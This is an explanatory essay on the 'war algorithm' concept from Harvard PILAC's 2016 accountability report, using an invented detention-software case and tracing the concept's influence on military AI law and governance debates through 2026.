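*War-Algorithm Accountability* calls for somebody to answer for power over the design, development or use of a war algorithm. That could be a government, a general, a programmer, a lawyer, an industry body or a member of an armed group. The report adapts a scheme that a committee of the International Law Association developed for international organizations. The scheme has three "axes": state responsibility, individual responsibility for international crimes, and what the report calls scrutiny governance.

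An invented case shows how differently these work. Suppose an occupying army holds 1,200 civilians as security risks and uses software to rank them for release. The software treats a shared phone number as a sign that people belong to the same armed group, but whole families in this town share one phone, so 140 harmless people land at the bottom of the list. Officers review the files from the top, never reach the bottom, and keep these people locked up for eight months after any reason to hold them has gone.

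In *Predicting Enemies* (2018), Ashley Deeks predicted that the US military might use algorithms to determine whom to detain and for how long. She expected the military to borrow from domestic criminal justice programs, which critics had already attacked for biased data and lack of transparency.

To hold a state responsible, a lawyer has to identify the rule, show a breach, attribute it to the state, consider any excuses, and settle the remedy. The rule here is in the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which requires an occupier to release interned civilians once the reasons for holding them no longer exist. It also calls for periodic reviews, every six months if possible. The missed reviews are easier to prove than a failure to release people when required, because the state might argue that its officers honestly believed these people were dangerous. Bo and colleagues note that it can be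 hard to establish when unintended harm amounts to a breach.

The officers' actions are easy to attribute to the state because the officers belong to its army. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) applies the same principle to cyber weapons. The software error is a poor excuse, since the officers could have opened the remaining files by hand. The state would have to release the detainees and should compensate them.

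But someone has to bring the claim. The detainees may have no international court that will hear them, and their own government may be too weak to help or may choose to drop the matter as part of a peace deal. The detainees may never learn that software ranked them. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that responsibility between states does not require the record of a decision to reach a legislature, an independent overseer or the public.

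**Individual criminal responsibility.** A prosecutor must prove that the accused committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction, and the court must consider any justification or excuse before it convicts. Unlawful confinement of protected civilians can be a war crime, but the difficulty is usually proving what the accused intended and knew. In this case the developer made a careless assumption about phones, the purchasing office believed the sales presentation, and the officers trusted the list. It is quite possible that nobody committed a crime in confining 140 people for eight months.

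The case changes if a clerk warned the camp commander in the third month that the software was mistaking families for armed cells and the commander did nothing, because he then at least knew of the risk. But it is disputed whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, and Bo and colleagues expect unpredictable weapons to revive that dispute. Scharf and Bazzy, who write about software that proposes targets, would have courts adapt the existing rules on commanders and accessories. They do not go as far as strict liability, which would not require proof of a guilty mind.

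PILAC's conclusion cites the Nuremberg tribunal's principle that international crimes are "committed by men, not by abstract entities". The authors suspect that it will become harder to apply as systems learn and as more people and machines share control. The camp is already an example, since each person involved contributed only a little to the result.

**Scrutiny governance** is monitoring and regulation that do not depend on proving a legal wrong. In *War-Algorithm Accountability*, it includes independent monitors, new legal norms, non-binding codes of conduct, self-regulation among developers, and technical designs that build in legal requirements or make algorithms easier to audit. The army could have tested the ranking on old cases whose outcomes it knew, recorded which data pushed each person down the list, and let an outside monitor check fifty of the lowest-ranked files every month.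 The developer could have designed the software so that it could bring a review forward but never delay one. Any of these measures might have exposed the problem with the phones within weeks.

The 1949 rules on detention don't mention computers, and a lawyer could apply them to this camp without the concept of a war algorithm. The concept is more useful for persuading somebody to inspect the software before it keeps people locked up. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* similarly recommends building legality into decision-support systems throughout their life, in addition to the formal legal review of new weapons. Good records could also help in court. Bo and colleagues think digital logs and audits might make it easier to trace a violation to particular people, although opaque software makes this harder.

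Scrutiny governance has a weakness, which is that much of it is voluntary. *War-Algorithm Accountability* concedes that many existing initiatives have ideological or commercial motives, and that some may become influential despite their flaws because there are so few formal rules. It recommends softer measures to supplement legal responsibility, which is so rare in practice. But an army that lets outsiders inspect its detention files would probably have read them anyway. A limit built into software depends less on continuing goodwill, provided the army agrees to buy software with that limit and doesn't later have it removed.

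## How the concept and its predictions fared from 2016 to 2026

Six weeks after *War-Algorithm Accountability* came out, Anderson, a leading opponent of a ban on autonomous weapons, gave it a warm review. He called it "an important, original intervention" and broadly agreed with its approach to accountability. He expected to disagree with it on some points of the law of war, but he didn't find that interesting, since people who start from different legal views usually reach different conclusions. He thought he might have a more interesting disagreement about how it used accountability to bridge the gap between humans and machines, but he didn't explain it in the review because he was still thinking the arguments through.

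Anderson also thought the report contributed to debates about opaque software "controlling dangerous physical objects". The software in a missile or a self-driving car fits that description, but much of the software that interested the authors doesn't control anything. He hoped they would explain their ideas in a post on Lawfare. They wrote one in June 2017, and their main example was software that only analyzes images.

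### The Pentagon's drone videos

In April 2017 the US Department of Defense created the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven, which was to receive $70 million once Congress approved the transfer. Its first job was to help analysts who watched drone video from Iraq and Syria. Lewis and colleagues describe three 90-day phases. The team would first organize the labeling of data and obtain algorithms, then work out what computing power it needed, and finally connect the software to existing intelligence projects.

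Such software easily meets the definition of a war algorithm, though it isn't a weapon. Its labels may influence whom soldiers think they can lawfully attack. Suppose it labels a man as armed because he is carrying a long metal pipe. A tired analyst accepts the label, and a pilot later kills the man with a missile. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover this attack, because people selected the target and fired the missile.

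The authors pointed out that there are more possibilities than "combatant" and "civilian". The man might be a medic, a chaplain, a member of an organized armed group, or a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting. They also asked whether the labels would cover "hostile intent", which matters under the American rules on opening fire. But they did not know which labels the team would use, and applying the label "truck" requires far less legal judgment than applying "hostile". Their example shows how labeling could contribute to an unlawful attack, but it is not evidence that Maven's software had done so.

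They also wrote that the team embodied their concept. That description is reasonable, but the team's similar name doesn't show that anyone at the Pentagon had read their report.

In 2017, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who was in charge of finding the team's technology, already had wider plans, including for logistics, communications, command and control, and targeting. By 2026 the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project, was helping the United States increase the number and pace of its military operations in Iran.

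### From algorithms to the people who use them

In 2018, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative gave Modirzadeh and Lewis a two-year grant of $280,000. Hwang wrote in *AI Initiative Supporting Independent Analysis on the Algorithms of War* that they would compare how different countries design and use war algorithms and explore ways to test the technology in light of international law. PILAC used "war algorithms" in the title of a research project on these questions.

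The term was still prominent when Lewis (2020), in *Three Pathways to Secure Greater Respect for International Law concerning War Algorithms*, argued that the talks on autonomous weapons had reached an impasse. Some governments thought existing law was enough, while others wanted new rules. Almost all of their efforts concerned weapons, so they rarely considered other military uses of algorithms. He recommended that states publicly explain what they think the law requires, regulate their own conduct, and try to influence the conduct of others. For example, a government could announce that an officer must read every detention file, put this into its army's orders, and refuse to share detention software with allies that don't do the same. None of this requires a new treaty, which is an advantage during an impasse, but governments can also refuse to explain their positions.

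Two years later, Lewis's chapter *On ‘Responsible AI’ in War* (2022) mentioned war algorithms only in a footnote, as part of the project's title. The chapter concerns what people must be able to do to respect international law when an army uses AI. Those who act for the state need to understand how the tool will perform in the particular circumstances, assess its legality in advance, impose any limits the law requires, and check afterwards whether the use was lawful. Outsiders, such as another government's lawyers, need to be able to discover that the use occurred and attribute it to a state. Staff of the International Criminal Court need to be able to connect it to a person and judge what that person knew and intended.

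This turns the 2016 worries about attribution, control, foreseeability and reconstructability into something like a checklist. It also shows why secrecy is a problem. Lewis describes a "double black box", in which armed forces conceal technology that is already hard to understand. If they never disclose that software chose whom to detain, outsiders can't begin their part of the checklist. This standard is very demanding, however, because armies also conceal many operations that involve no AI, and outsiders have the same difficulty with those.

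### Cognitive agency

By January 2025 the term had disappeared from PILAC's main work on the subject. Lewis and Sweeney never use it in *Exercising Cognitive Agency* (2025), although they define AI as the simulation of natural intelligence through "constructed systems" or other machines. They start with a legal obligation rather than the software, and ask what thinking the obligation requires from people.

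They defend two premises. The first is that only humans can administer the performance of a state's obligations under international humanitarian law (IHL), meaning that a human must be in charge of making sure the state does what the law requires. The second is that this human must exercise "cognitive agency", which requires knowing the obligation, intending in good faith to fulfill it, and ensuring that someone or something performs each of the necessary mental tasks well enough. Software may perform some of those tasks if the law permits it.

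Someone who applies the framework therefore chooses an obligation, lists the mental tasks it involves, decides which of them AI may perform or assist with, and works out what the responsible human must still do. Lewis and Sweeney list the tasks for two obligations but do not take the last two steps.

One is the rule against attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. Applying it involves eight tasks, including gathering information about civilians, considering whether the information is good enough, estimating the harm, and judging how much harm would be excessive. Suppose a program estimates that a strike on an ammunition depot would kill four civilians. An officer who knows that the estimate ignores people sheltering in the basement next door can correct it, while one who just clicks "approve" arguably isn't exercising cognitive agency at all. But under the framework, officers might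 sometimes even have a duty to use well-tested software, if it gives them a more accurate picture of where civilians are.

The other obligation concerns the internment of foreign civilians on security grounds. Its tasks include deciding what counts as a threat, deciding whether a particular person poses one, and reconsidering that decision at least twice a year. With a similar list, one could identify what went wrong in the invented detention camp, where officers never cleared their backlog and so didn't reconsider any decisions.

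The first premise has fairly good support. When states developed this body of law, they could act only through people. In 2024, ten countries, including the United States and Britain, told the expert group in Geneva in a paper that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, but "not machines". Russia wrote that responsibility rests with the official who gives the system its mission and orders its use. Lewis and Sweeney found no state with the opposite view, though they admit that this doesn't prove agreement.

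The second premise is easier to dispute. The authors deduce it from how the law is supposed to work and concede that "cognitive agency" is not a recognized legal term, yet they present the premise as a description of existing law, not a new policy. A government that disliked the consequences could answer that it never agreed to them.

How strict the framework is depends on answers that it leaves to states. Two governments could both say they were following it even if one reserved every task for humans and the other let software do nearly everything, provided that a conscientious officer had good reason to trust the software.

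Cognitive agency still avoids some of the problems with "war algorithm". It excludes the payroll program, because a state doesn't normally perform its IHL obligations by paying salaries. It includes the officer who scores buildings from a printed table, since she too may be following a procedure without thinking about the law. It also matters less whether algorithms could ever make IHL's value judgments, because even an excellent program would not relieve the humans of their duty. This brings PILAC quite close to Kgomosotho's position. But the new framework concerns only the obligations of states, while the 2016 report also called for armed groups, programmers and companies to be held accountable.

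PILAC soon presented the framework to governments. According to Harvard Law School, more than 90 diplomats attended a February 2025 workshop at Egypt's UN mission in New York, where Modirzadeh and Lewis drew heavily on the new paper.

### Aid and facial recognition

The interest in humanitarian work continued after the vocabulary changed. Modirzadeh and Lewis had discussed war algorithms with aid workers in November 2016, at the event recorded in PHAP's *Expert Briefing*. Lewis and Wiheba returned to the subject in *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict* (2026), which applies the cognitive-agency framework throughout. The paper does not use the term "war algorithm" or list the 2016 report among its sources.

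They suggest that officials first identify the legal obligation and its humanitarian purpose, then the mental tasks involved, and then the role AI would play in those tasks. They also suggest asking whether AI would help or harm the humanitarian purpose, and whether a responsible human could still exercise cognitive agency.

In one of their examples, a state wants to use facial recognition where displaced people collect aid, because some people have been collecting twice while others may have received nothing. The software compares each face with a database of registered people and reports a match, a non-match or an uncertain result. This could reduce fraud and shorten the lines. But a woman may be missing from the database because she fled before anyone could register her, or the software may make more mistakes with faces like hers. The law forbids discrimination in distributing aid, and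 a non-match doesn't prove that she isn't entitled to it. An official at the site therefore needs enough time, knowledge and authority to overrule the software. Armed forces might also obtain the face scans later and use them to detain or attack people. Officials at the site can't prevent that, so someone has to consider the risk before the state buys the system.

Their other example is a model that forecasts hunger and suggests routes for relief convoys. It might reveal villages that everyone had overlooked or neglect those that nobody had collected data about. Lewis and Wiheba don't decide whether a state should use either system. They acknowledge that there are few public examples of states relying extensively on AI for such work, and they want officials to think about these uses before they come under pressure to buy the systems.

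### How other writers used the term

The clearest uptake of "war algorithm" was among specialists in legal reviews of weapons. Many states have a treaty obligation to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would violate international law. Vestner and Rossi (2021), in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, argued that reviewers of AI used in targeting must also check whether the system can follow the rules on attacks. A commander using an ordinary missile can apply most of those rules at the time of use. If software performs part of the assessment, engineers have to translate the law into technical specifications, so the legal review and the technical testing begin to merge. Vestner and Rossi use "war algorithms" in their title but "AI-enabled systems" in their abstract.

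Tobias Vestner returned to the subject with Nicolò Borgesano in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025). They write that AI and cyber tools can be characterized as war algorithms "when used for military purposes". They don't cite or restate the 2016 definition, which covers a delivery company's navigation software if it *could* operate in relation to armed conflict. Their wording would cover that software only once somebody used it for a military purpose. It also leaves out the original definition's reference to a constructed system.

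Their version is probably more practical because it sets a time for the review. They recommend reviewing civilian software when a state acquires it for use in conflict. They also borrow a rule of thumb from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, that only significant changes to a tool require a new review. This may be hard to apply to software that keeps learning, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

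Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh invented the term to get away from a narrow focus on weapons, but these writers use it for a review procedure that states designed for weapons and ways of fighting. Such a review would not normally cover software that allocates food.

Other scholars prefer the term "algorithmic warfare". *Algorithmic Warfare: Taking Stock of a Research Programme*, from the Center for War Studies in Denmark, surveys research on automated, autonomous and AI technologies in international armed conflict. It covers much of the same subject matter as the Harvard report but does not use the three-part test.

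### Ten years of talks on weapons

In 2016, PILAC attributed the slow progress on regulation partly to poor technical knowledge, military secrecy and the lack of an agreed definition. That December, states set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The GGE gave the subject a more formal forum but did not produce a treaty.

Secrecy remained an obstacle, as *War-Algorithm Accountability* had anticipated. In his 2022 chapter, Lewis reported that armed forces were still deeply reluctant to reveal how they configured their systems, even when they claimed to follow the law. But he saw the main deadlock as a dispute among governments over whether they needed new law at all. Although they agreed on some general principles, their views on this question looked irreconcilable, and a perfect definition of an autonomous weapon would not have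 reconciled them.

Bode and colleagues (2023) emphasize politics even more. China, Russia and the United States approached the technology and the talks differently, and the CCW works by consensus, so a few determined governments can stall the talks. Bode and colleagues think a group of states might have to lead a separate process outside the CCW, as other groups did for earlier weapons bans.

In November 2023, the parties to the CCW asked the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument, without deciding what kind, and to report to their review conference in 2026. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), governments meeting in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026 to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft the text, and governments left open whether it will be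 legally binding. The same article reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement and that Russia had also resisted binding rules.

In 2026 states agreed to begin drafting although they still had no common definition, which is evidence against the strongest version of the 2016 complaint about definitions. The weaker version could still hold, because the drafters will have to decide which weapons the text covers, and a government that dislikes the rules can still ask for a definition that excludes its own weapons.

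### Software beyond weapons

*War-Algorithm Accountability*'s expectation that some of the important software would be outside weapons has held up better. The most prominent evidence comes from Gaza. *Autonomous Decision-Making in Armed Conflict* (Sowemimo, 2026) discusses reports that Israel used systems called Lavender, Habsora and Where's Daddy? to generate targets at unprecedented speed in 2023 and 2024. These are decision-support systems, so humans still decide whether to attack.

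Accounts differ on how much those humans decided. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked before they authorized a bombing. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools for analysts. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* refers readers to an essay that tries to reconcile the opposing accounts. If the magazine was right, a human was formally in the loop but had little time to exercise judgment, and a treaty limited to weapons that attack without human intervention would not address that problem.

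The evidence from Gaza therefore supports looking beyond weapons, but only to software that helps people choose whom to attack. There is less evidence for other uses. Lewis's 2022 chapter mentions reports that Israel filtered social media data to predict attacks and made more than 200 arrests, though he wasn't sure whether the software counted as AI. Lewis and Sweeney cite a Danish Refugee Council model that forecasts displacement one to three years ahead. They also wrote in January 2025 that most armed forces in most wars did not yet rely on AI for military operations.

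Governments also began to discuss the wider subject of "AI in the military domain". By November 2024, 52 states had endorsed a political declaration on responsible military AI that the United States launched in 2023. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, in resolution 79/239, asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on military AI, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. His report followed in June 2025. That September the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, for which Kgomosotho wrote his note on terminology, published *Responsible by Design*, a guidance report on the risks, opportunities and governance of military AI in general.

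This is much closer to the scope that Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh wanted, but military AI and war algorithms are different categories. A missile defense that follows fixed rules is a war algorithm, although many people wouldn't call it AI. Military AI also includes systems that armed forces use in peacetime, even those that couldn't operate in relation to a war. Lewis and Wiheba found in July 2026 that the new discussions were mainly about autonomous weapons, targeting, cyber operations and battlefield decision support, and far less about humanitarian work.

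The 2016 report preceded this change, but that alone does not show that it contributed to it. Lewis spoke at an international summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, three months before the General Assembly acted, but speaking there is not evidence of influence on the resolution. The workshop for diplomats in New York took place after the vote. Governments also had a more obvious reason to look beyond autonomous weapons, since armies were already using decision-support software in war.
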